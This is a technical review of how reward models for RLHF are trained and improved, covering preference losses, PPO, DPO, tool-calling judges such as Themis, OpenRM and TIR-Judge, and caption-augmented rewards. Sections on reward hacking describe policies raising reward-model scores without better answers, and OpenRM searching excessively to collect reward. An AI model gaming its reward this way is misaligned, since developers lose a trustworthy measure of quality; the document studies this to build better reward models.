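# Improving Reward Models: External Tools, Added Information and Fine-Grained Feedback Compared with Changes to Training

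## What a reward model learns from and where it can be improved

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that rates how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use it in place of a human judge because training a model by trial and error requires far more judgements than people could make. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the policy (the language model that writes the answers) learns to write answers that score well. Errors in the reward model pass into the policy during this training.

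Researchers have tried to improve reward models in two ways. Some give the model more to learn from, such as search results, reference texts or labels on individual sentences. Others keep their existing comparisons between responses and change how the model learns from them. A new loss function costs much less than detailed labels, so developers could save money wherever the second approach can replace the first.

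### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Annotators compare answers because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For the reward model, OpenAI removed the last layer, which predicts the next word, from a language model with 6 billion parameters and had the network output a single number instead.

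To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the other one and r for the reward model's score. Then

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

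loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and a loss of −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with a stronger push for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

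The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.37, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The label also provides very little information, since it records one choice between two texts that may each be hundreds of words long.

The labels are noisy too. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of annotators whose labels were in the training data, and 69.6% accurate for annotators whose labels were not. On these figures, a reward model predicts an annotator's choice roughly as well as a second annotator would. But two annotators can easily agree on the wrong answer, so these figures don't measure how often the labels are correct.

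### From a score to a better policy

The most familiar way to use the scores is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes high-scoring answers more probable, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of

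r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a fixed reference model, typically the policy before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. This training can have a large effect. In OpenAI's tests, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

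Best-of-N samples N answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It has to generate N answers for every one it delivers, but it doesn't change the policy's weights, so it needs no training run. It depends only on the order of the scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that, at equal average reward, human judges found best-of-N and PPO answers similar in quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Many papers on reward models test them with best-of-N first because it shows, without a training run, whether the scores pick good answers.

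A different method does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective above and used the fact that it has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for r gives

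r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs with this loss, without first fitting a reward model or sampling during training. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the other by 3, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.3. The difference is again 0.8, so the loss is again 0.37.

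A DPO-trained model can thus also serve as a reward model, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that DPO and related methods generally do worse at scoring answers than models trained explicitly for it. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, a separate reward model tends to work better when preference pairs are scarce or the assumed model of preferences is wrong, while DPO tends to work better when the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences directly.

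### Reward hacking

Each of these methods searches for answers with high scores, but a score is only a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score without improving its answers. The usual measurement of it comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

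The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-N, the curve followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising past that point makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on N up to 1,000 and found that it still held for N up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, d(α − β log d). In their runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

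The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) does not avoid this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern under RLHF, DPO and selection at the moment of use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that developers must check the finished system against fresh human judgements, since a high score from the reward model is weak evidence that the system is good.

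More pairs of the same kind help, but the returns shrink quickly. Gao and colleagues saw higher gold scores and less decline with more comparisons, and almost no learning below about 2,000. In their test, four passes over the same pairs gave the same gold score as one, while one pass over four times as many pairs did substantially better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. If this relationship held exactly and K were large enough not to limit the gain, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 11%.

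That is a strong reason to look for something other than more of the same pairs. The law is limited, however, because the labels in both experiments came from the gold model itself, with at most some random noise. Neither experiment included annotators who are consistently fooled in one direction.

### One pair and three faults

Real annotators sometimes prefer a wrong answer because it is better written. Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the correct year is 1931. One answer gives three polished sentences about the engineer and the opening ceremony but dates the opening to 1934. The other is just "It opened in 1931." The annotator can't look up the date and picks the polished answer, so the wrong answer enters the dataset as y_w. If the reward model gives it 1.2 and the correct answer 0.4, that counts as a fairly good prediction, and training widens the gap. A policy trained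 on many such pairs learns to write polished paragraphs whether or not the year is correct.

The problem here is missing evidence, because neither the annotator nor the reward model can see the date. Such pairs are not rare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a large preference dataset, mentions prompts on which people without expertise in the subject could not easily determine the better answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a regression to compare annotators' overall scores with separate ratings for ten types of error. Refusing to answer affected the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected it much less. It is unclear from the regression whether people missed the factual errors or minded them less, but the effect on a reward model trained on those scores is the same either way.

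If the annotator has an almanac, she picks the plain answer and the label is right, but it still does not record what was wrong with the other answer. From this pair alone, a reward model could equally learn that short answers are better than long ones, or that people do not care about ribbons. Liu, Shi and Sun give a similar real example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check the latest sources. The preferred answer was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not separate these qualities. *Skywork-Reward-V2* treats this as a basic flaw in how people design preference data, because the dataset contains both answers but not the difference that made one preferable.

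The remaining fault is in how the reward model learns. Suppose it trains on thousands of correctly labelled pairs of answers about dates, in which long answers win as often as short ones and only the right year separates winners from losers. Together, the pairs are enough to establish that the annotators were rewarding the right year, but the model can still miss this by memorising its training examples or relying on a small, incidental feature of style. The experiment by Gao and colleagues is good evidence that this happens, because every label was correct by construction and the policies still ended up exploiting the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of stylistic bias in models that judge answers, traced such biases to the training data and concluded that standard RLHF pipelines magnify subtle artefacts into misaligned preferences.

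Ouyang and colleagues fixed a fault of this kind without new labels. When they shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. They stopped the overfitting by processing all pairs from one prompt as one unit, which also improved accuracy on held-out data considerably.

### Richer data or different training

In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) contrast enriching the data a reward model learns from with changing how it is trained. In their account, most earlier work enriched the data. Some of it brings in external tools or further sources of information. They cite Themis, a reward model that calls tools, and Fact-RLHF, which supplies reference texts. Other work, such as Fine-Grained RLHF, uses fine-grained signals, which are feedback on part of an answer or on one quality of it. A few papers combine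 such signals. Liu, Shen and colleagues think the training framework had received less attention than it deserved, and they propose training the reward model and a language model together.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) made the opposite complaint in the same year. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, they argued that researchers kept refining models and largely overlooked the data. They trained one reward model on about 54,000 pairs that GPT-4 had filtered, and another on about 30,000 pairs that human annotators had then reviewed. Training on the smaller, reviewed set gave higher average accuracy, 68.3% against 67.5% for a model with 13 billion parameters and 71.4% against 70.4% for one with 65 billion. These gains are small, and on one of the four benchmarks the larger model did slightly worse with the reviewed data.

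The line between giving a reward model better information and changing how it is trained is blurred. A tool-calling reward model such as Themis needs its tools every time it scores an answer, so it differs from a standard reward model in more than its data. Methods that use labels on spans or steps also need a loss that can use those labels. Zhong and colleagues divide the field differently, into collecting preferences, modelling rewards and using those rewards. They place fine-grained annotation rules under collection and step-by-step scoring under modelling.

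A workable way to distinguish data changes from changes to the training framework is to hold the underlying language model fixed and ask whether the reward model receives information that the original preference pairs did not contain. If it does, during training or at scoring time, the change is on the data side, whatever else it alters. If the same pairs go in and only the loss, the architecture or the procedure differs, the change is to the training framework. A search result, a source passage or a mark showing which sentence is wrong is new information. The human review by Hu and colleagues is also a data change because it added the reviewers' verdicts, even though it left fewer pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together adds no new information, and neither does an auxiliary loss (a second training objective added to the first) if it draws on the same pairs.

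In the bridge example, the test separates the remedies fairly cleanly. A search engine or an almanac supplies the year, and a mark on "1934" shows which part of the fluent answer was wrong. A better loss supplies neither, but it may still help if the underlying language model learned the right year in its earlier training and enough correct labels elsewhere teach the reward model to use it. If the bridge is too obscure for the language model to have learned the year, changing the loss won't supply it.

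## Reward models trained to call tools

An ordinary reward model scores an answer using only what its weights already contain. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, a reward model that can call seven external tools and read the results before it gives a score. It can, for example, check a sum with a calculator or look up last week's weather.

Themis learned to use tools by copying examples, while two later systems, OpenRM and TIR-Judge, learned through reinforcement learning. Reward models that use tools differ from reward models that judge whether a tool-using agent chose the right action, which are the subject of *ToolPRMBench* (2026).

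### How Themis scores an answer

Li and colleagues built Themis on Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. One of their examples is a word problem about sharing out fruit, to which the correct answer is 96. The answer under review arrives at 94 because it works out 60 − (2 × 12) as 34. Themis handles it in five stages:

1. Thought: the model writes that it needs a calculator to check the working.
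2. Action: it names the tool and copies out each calculation as the input.
3. Observation: the calculator returns the result that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34.
4. Rationale: the model writes a short explanation of why the final answer is wrong.
5. Reward: a scoring layer reads everything so far and outputs a single number.

If a question needs several tools, the model repeats the first three stages before it writes the rationale. The scoring layer is the same as in an ordinary reward model, except that its input includes this trace as well as the prompt and the answer.

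Themis has to learn to write traces as well as to score, so its loss has two parts:

total loss = L_RM + α [ Σ_t ( L_tool(t) + β L_observation(t) ) + ω L_rationale ].

L_RM is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed on the scores at the end of the trace. The other terms are language-modelling losses, each the negative log-probability of some text in a training trace. L_tool(t) covers the thought and the tool call at step t, L_observation(t) covers what the tool returned, and L_rationale covers the explanation. Li and colleagues set α to 1 and used β and ω as switches, each 0 or 1. With α at 0, Themis becomes an ordinary reward model. HAF-RM also adds language-model training to a ranking loss, but without tools.

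Existing preference pairs contain no tool calls, so Li and colleagues built TARA, a dataset of 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items, each with a question, a right answer and a wrong answer. The tools are a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Wikipedia search and Google search. Some questions require the calendar and then the weather service. GPT-4 wrote the thoughts and tool calls, people ran the tools, and GPT-4 then wrote the rationales. GPT-4 also wrote many of the wrong answers, with instructions to make them hard to tell from the right ones. Li and colleagues removed traces with invalid formats, failed calls or more than three steps. During training, they also blanked a random 1% of tool outputs to teach Themis to handle tool failures.

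Tool results are therefore not the only new information that Themis gets. During training it also learns from GPT-4's written opinion of the answers.

### Results on TARA

Li and colleagues measured how often each model gave the right answer the higher score. The table compares Themis, trained on all the tools together, with a plain reward model they also built on Vicuna-7B.

| Category | Source of the wrong answers | No tools (%) | Themis (%) |
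|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Altered right answers | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Weather | Altered right answers | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Calendar, then weather | Altered right answers | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| Calculator | GPT-4 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Code | A code-writing model | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Translation | GPT-4 | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia search | GPT-4 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | Outside preference dataset | 72.4 | 64.9 |
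| All items | | 75.6 | 93.3 |

Most of the overall 17.7-point gain comes from translation, which has 300 of the 1,469 test items and accounts for about two-thirds of the additional correct answers. Without translation, the averages would be about 86% and 94%.

The translation baseline is also odd, because the plain model was right only a third of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. It had probably learned a pattern from the training pairs that led to wrong answers in the test. Themis clearly avoided this, but it's hard to say how much of the 57-point gain came from having a translator.

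The plain model chose the right answer to 83.5% of the weather questions, which is suspiciously high because it cannot look up facts such as the humidity in Sydney on a particular day in June 2023. Li and colleagues made all the weather questions from the same lists of cities, dates and measurements, and made the wrong answers by altering the right ones. The plain model may have seen the same facts in training under a different wording, or the altered values may have looked implausible. Either way, a model can do well on these questions without any evidence, which is a real danger when training and test items come from one pipeline.

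Only the Google items take both answers from an existing preference dataset, WebGPT Comparisons. On these items Themis scored 64.9% and the plain model 72.4%, a difference of ten answers out of 134. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the sources, many of them from Reddit. When they trained a separate model for each tool, Themis beat the plain model on the Google items by 76.1% to 65.1%, so the first result is weak evidence that searching lowers accuracy.

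A larger test suggests a modest benefit. Li and colleagues added WebGPT pairs and 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, to the training data. Themis then scored 69.5% on about 2,400 held-out WebGPT pairs, compared with 66.7% for the plain model. This 2.8-point difference is probably a better estimate than the 17.7 points of Themis's advantage on answers that weren't written for TARA.

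Using a larger model helped only a little. Themis reached 95.2% when Li and colleagues built it on a model with 33 billion parameters. How much of the model they trained mattered more. The 7-billion-parameter version dropped to 82.6% when they used LoRA, a method that needs less compute and trains only a small set of added weights, leaving the rest unchanged.

### What the tools contributed

Li and colleagues removed terms from the loss to see which parts of Themis mattered. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.9% without the observation term and to 89.3% without the rationale term. Most of the drop was on questions that need the calendar and then the weather service, where accuracy fell from 99.3% to 73.5% without the observation term and to 68.7% without the rationale term. Themis apparently has to learn how to use one tool's result in the next call.

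Neither change removes the tool results. With β at 0, Themis no longer learns to predict what a tool will return, but it can still read the result before scoring. The plain baseline lacks the tools, the traces and the language-modelling losses all at once. To separate their effects, Li and colleagues would have needed a model with the same extra losses but no tool results. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that part of the gain comes from the extra training or from the opinions in GPT-4's rationales.

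In the experiment with the larger training mixture, Themis scored 77.6% on HH-RLHF and the plain model scored 72.3%. This gain of about five points looks more like an effect of the extra training than of tool use, because many HH-RLHF comparisons depend on tone, helpfulness or safety, where a calculator or a weather service is of little use.

One experiment tests whether Themis uses its tools. Li and colleagues took items that Themis had judged correctly and changed the tool outputs, for example from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the right answer became the wrong one. They report only a marginal drop in accuracy and conclude that the scores follow the tool. This is their most direct evidence, but they don't give the size of the drop or the number of items changed. If the conclusion is right, a tool that returns false information will usually lead to a wrong score.

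The results on outside data are mixed. On 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, with no training on that dataset, Themis scored 55.0%, which is within the range of guessing on so few items. The plain model scored 35.8%, well below chance. After training on 500 more HH-RLHF pairs, Themis reached 70.0% and the plain model 65.8%, a difference of about six answers. The version without the observation term did slightly better than full Themis both times, at 55.8% and 71.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, Themis chose the right option 36.8% of the time and the plain model 30.7%. This six-point gain is believable, since search should help with questions like these.

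Li and colleagues also trained two policies with PPO, one on scores from Themis and the other on scores from the plain model. People compared the two policies' answers to 200 prompts. The policy trained with Themis won an average of 32% of comparisons across four domains, and because many comparisons were ties, it won more often than it lost in all four. It did especially well on factual questions and arithmetic. This is encouraging because the purpose of a reward model is to train policies. But both policies trained on TARA's own prompts, and Li and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

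### Searching for evidence about long answers

Themis learns to use tools by imitating traces that GPT-4 wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model instead tries its own sequences of tool calls, and training makes the ones that lead to a correct judgement more probable. This requires training data that labels the better answer, but no examples of how to check it.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this method to train OpenRM, a judge for long answers that require outside knowledge. They started from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenRM reads a question and two answers, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or a collection of research papers, and names the better answer with a short explanation. It can search several times before deciding. Because it outputs a choice and not a score, PPO can't use it directly, but it can pick the preferred answers for DPO.

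Its reward during training is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool.

R_EM is 1 if OpenRM chose the correct answer and 0 if it did not. R_tool gives credit for choosing a suitable tool, and λ was 0.5 in the main version. The total reward is 1.5 for a correct choice with a suitable tool, 1 for a correct choice without one, and 0 for a wrong choice, however good the search was.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same judgement. Hu, Shi and colleagues sampled five at a time. If the five earn rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.68. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.03 for the two best attempts, 0.29 for the middle one and −1.18 for the failures. It then makes attempts with positive values more likely and those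 with negative values less likely. If all five attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that example.

Human labels for long technical answers are expensive, so Hu, Shi and colleagues generated more than 27,000 training pairs automatically. For each pair, they had a language model write a question about a document and then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as the better one. They made 2,000 test pairs the same way, with 500 on Wikipedia topics, 500 on scientific research and 1,000 on medicine.

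On these tests, OpenRM averaged 91.3%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% without tools and 62.8% with them, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63.2% with tools. A more useful comparison is RM-R1, a judge of the same size that reasons in text before deciding. It scored 54.2% as released and 68.0% after training on the OpenRM data, so training on the same kind of pairs accounts for only part of OpenRM's lead.

It's less clear that the labels pick out the better answer. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the labels on only 33% of the medical pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 36%. With 1,000 pairs, these results are too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be due to chance. Both models regularly preferred the answer written without the document. Fluent writing may have hidden mistakes in those answers, or some of them may really have been better. The labels don't show which, because they record only which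 answer was written with the document, and the method deliberately leaves out human annotation.

The pairs can also contain clues unrelated to evidence. In one example, one answer begins by stating that the provided information does not discuss the topic, while the other names the research competition that the question is about. A model could learn to use such phrases and score well without searching.

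On two outside benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench, OpenRM averaged 78.5% and RRM-7B, another text-only judge, averaged 78.1%. Hu, Shi and colleagues point out that RRM-7B used 420,000 training examples, about fifteen times as many as OpenRM, and that some of them resemble the RewardBench test items. OpenRM may well use its data more efficiently, but it led RRM-7B by only 0.4 points on these benchmarks, compared with 37 points on the OpenRM test pairs.

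The gains from using OpenRM to train other models are also small. Hu, Shi and colleagues used OpenRM to select preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The model's average accuracy on three sets of knowledge questions rose from 45.9% to 48.0%. Answers selected by RM-R1 raised it to 47.1%, so the search tools added at most about one point. On TriviaQA, one of the three sets, the model trained with OpenRM's choices did slightly worse than the original.

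One of their examples suggests a reason. For a question about foreign influences on Romanian culture, OpenRM ran a search that returned material on Slavic influences. Its output described this material as consistent with one of the answers, but it chose that answer mainly because it was more detailed. A text-only judge could have chosen it on the same basis without searching.

### Checking answers by running code

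Language models can struggle to check some requirements that are easy to state. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter that must be entirely in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, working in text alone, counted 23 Os in one answer and 20 in the other, and chose the wrong answer. The paper's judge, TIR-Judge, wrote a short Python program that counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, and found that the second was not entirely in capitals.

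TIR-Judge can write code, read the output and continue reasoning, with at most three runs per judgement. It can score a single answer from 1 to 10, choose between two answers, or pick the best from a longer list. Xu and colleagues trained it with a reward that depends mainly on being right:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · I),

where R_c is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise. I is 1 only if the output has the required format and the code runs without errors and within the limit of three. A correct judgement with clean code earns 1, a correct judgement with broken code earns 0.1, and a wrong judgement earns 0.

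Xu and colleagues used about 26,000 examples covering mathematics, code, reasoning, instruction-following, general helpfulness and safety. Some are human preference pairs. For the rest, they sampled answers from several language models and checked them against known solutions or with a program. Many of the labels are therefore more reliable than an annotator's impression, an advantage separate from the judge's own use of tools.

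Xu and colleagues trained two versions of TIR-Judge. For TIR-Judge-Distill, they collected about 10,000 successful judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model with access to a code interpreter. They trained their model to imitate these and then applied reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. It is first trained with reinforcement learning and then generates four judgements for each prompt. Xu and colleagues kept one correct, error-free judgement per prompt, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They trained the original model on these judgements and then applied reinforcement learning again.

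Both versions avoid training on the text that the interpreter returns, because a model can memorise outputs instead of learning to use them. Themis trained on tool outputs by default. It did slightly better on HH-RLHF without the observation term, which fits Xu and colleagues' concern, but its results on the chained weather questions suggest that learning to predict tool outputs can sometimes help.

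The table gives each judge's accuracy at choosing between two answers. PPE Correctness contains answers to problems with known solutions, IFBench tests instruction-following, CodeJudgeBench tests code, and RewardBench is a general test.

| Judge | PPE Correctness (%) | IFBench (%) | CodeJudgeBench (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 65.5 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with code, no further training | 65.7 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 86.2 |
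| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 73.0 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 89.1 |
| RRM-7B, text only | 65.4 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 82.2 |
| RRM-32B, text only | 75.3 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

Simply giving Qwen3-8B a code interpreter barely changed its accuracy on PPE Correctness and lowered it on the other three benchmarks. When the model had to score answers one at a time, its accuracy on IFBench fell from 55.9% to 27.1%. It had to learn to use the tool before it benefited. RewardAgent, which adds separate checkers to an ordinary reward model, scored 65.6% on PPE Correctness in the same comparison.

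Much of the gain did not require a teacher model. TIR-Judge-Zero, trained without one, scored higher than the distilled version on PPE Correctness but lower on IFBench. At the smaller size of 4 billion parameters, it scored 76.3% on PPE Correctness, compared with 71.3% for the distilled version.

Size can make up for the lack of a tool on some tasks. RRM-32B, with four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge 8B, matched it on PPE Correctness and did better on code. But it did much worse on IFBench, where a few lines of code can settle many of the questions.

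Unlike Li and colleagues, Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code execution was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This is much stronger evidence that the tool itself helps, because both judges had the same labels and the same kind of training.

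An interpreter helps with counting and calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as the year in the bridge example. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 84.1% on mathematics and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9%. But on factual questions, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 64.8% and Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues also cast some doubt on OpenRM's outside results. On RewardBench, they measured 85.2% for RM-R1 and 82.2% for RRM-7B, while Hu, Shi and colleagues had measured 68.3% and 78.5% for what appear to be the same models. Different prompts or scoring rules may explain the gap. By the higher figures, OpenRM's 77.7% would be behind both text-only judges.

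### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Xu and colleagues tested TIR-Judge using best-of-N with N = 16 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The table shows the number of problems solved by two policies, Qwen-2.5-32B and the much stronger Qwen-3-32B in its thinking mode.

| Method of choosing | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-32B, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 3 | 24 |
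| Most common answer | 4 | 26 |
| RRM-7B, comparing pairs | 8 | 25 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, comparing pairs | 13 | 25 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, scoring one at a time | 3 | 26 |

With the judge, the weaker policy's score rose from 3 of the 30 problems to 13. The stronger policy already solved 24, and choosing its most common answer worked as well as any judge. Thirty problems are too few to distinguish a score of 25 from one of 26.

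The last row matters more for training because PPO needs a score for each answer. When TIR-Judge scored the weaker policy's answers one at a time, selecting by its scores was no better than taking a single answer. This was an extreme case. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 programming tasks, scoring answers individually raised the number solved by Qwen-3-32B from 459 to 550, while comparing pairs raised it to 541. Still, good results on comparisons do not guarantee a good reward for PPO, and Xu and colleagues leave training a policy with TIR-Judge to future work.

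### When a tool call is worth making

A judge that can call tools also has to learn when not to call them. Li and colleagues included examples without tool calls to teach this, but they don't report how often Themis correctly avoided a call. In one of their examples, Themis writes that the answer is well-established knowledge and needs no check. It then calls Google with an empty query and gets dictionary definitions of the word "none". Themis ignores the result and still gives a sensible score.

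Reinforcement learning does not solve this automatically. When Hu, Shi and colleagues rewarded only correct choices, OpenRM largely stopped searching and became less accurate. When they also rewarded suitable tool calls after a wrong choice, it searched far too much, a form of reward hacking, because it could earn reward without judging well. Rewarding tool use only when the choice was correct avoided both problems. The size of that reward, λ, mattered less. Doubling it lowered average accuracy from 89.6% to 86.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

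Xu and colleagues used a blunter rule, giving TIR-Judge full reward on safety and general helpfulness prompts only if it did not use the interpreter. This teaches the model which kinds of prompt need code, but the developers had to sort the prompts in advance. A general question that includes a calculation could end up in the wrong group.

Stronger models have the same difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench when Xu and colleagues gave it a code interpreter. It sometimes made so many calls that it reached the limit without finishing. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of tool use in general, reports that language models overuse even relevant tools. It proposes judging each call by whether the model needs help, whether the tool is likely to provide it, and whether the benefit is worth the cost.

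More recent work still leaves it unclear when tools help. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared five judges that carry out explicit checks, some with tools and some by dividing the work among several models, and found uneven gains on three benchmarks. They argue that the field needs tests of how reliably a judge finds evidence, since ordinary preference benchmarks often contain everything needed for a decision. They see more need for tools when a judge assesses an agent's work, because the agent may claim that a program runs or a file exists, and only a check can confirm it.

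None of the three main systems has a published full cost per judgement. Li and colleagues warn that tool calls take time and depend on the network, but give no figure. Hu, Shi and colleagues also mention delays, and limit each OpenRM response to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Xu and colleagues report training costs of about $690 for TIR-Judge-Zero and $340 for the distilled version. They found that TIR-Judge took no longer than other judges that reason in text, partly because they had trained it on short judgements.

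An ordinary reward model uses much less compute than any of these, since it reads each answer once and writes nothing. It needs 16 readings to choose among 16 answers. TIR-Judge, comparing them two at a time in a knockout, needs 15 written judgements and up to 45 code executions. Scoring 100,000 answers one at a time during PPO could take up to 300,000 executions.

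## Reference texts and separate checkers as sources of evidence

A judge that runs its own searches and programs is slow, and it first has to learn when to use them. Developers can supply outside evidence more simply by adding a relevant text, such as a caption or a known correct answer, to the reward model's input. They can also leave the reward model unchanged and add the verdicts of separate checkers to its score.

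### Image captions in the reward model's input

LLaVA, an early model for answering questions about images, often described things that weren't there. When a user asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, it said the rider was a woman, although nobody was on the motorcycle. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce such errors with RLHF. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 preference pairs. Annotators chose the answer with fewer hallucinations (statements the image does not support) and considered helpfulness only to break ties.

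An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs often missed hallucinations. Sun and colleagues built it from the same kind of fine-tuned model as the policy, so it was likely to misread images in similar ways. If neither model detects that the motorcycle is parked, the reward model won't penalize the policy for inventing a rider.

Fact-RLHF adds text to the reward model's input. For most images, this text is five captions from COCO, an existing image dataset. For questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, it is three rationales, or short explanations of the right answer. The reward model receives this text during training and whenever it scores an answer. The preference pairs stay the same, and the captions cost nothing extra because they already existed. The factuality scorer in Fine-Grained RLHF also receives source passages as extra input.

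The policy gets only the image and the question, so it can't copy the captions or identify which details they mention. Its most reliable way to agree with them is to describe the picture correctly. A scorer with more information than the policy is therefore harder to fool, because it can catch errors about details the policy missed in the image.

But five captions leave out a lot, and the policy can still invent details that none of them contradicts. In one example that Sun and colleagues present as a success, the reference answer says only that the photo was taken at an airport in Houston, based on a welcome slogan, while the trained policy names a particular airport and places the scene in its baggage claim area. The reward model also needs captions for every image it scores, which are easy to provide for a prepared training set but not for a photo that a user has just taken.

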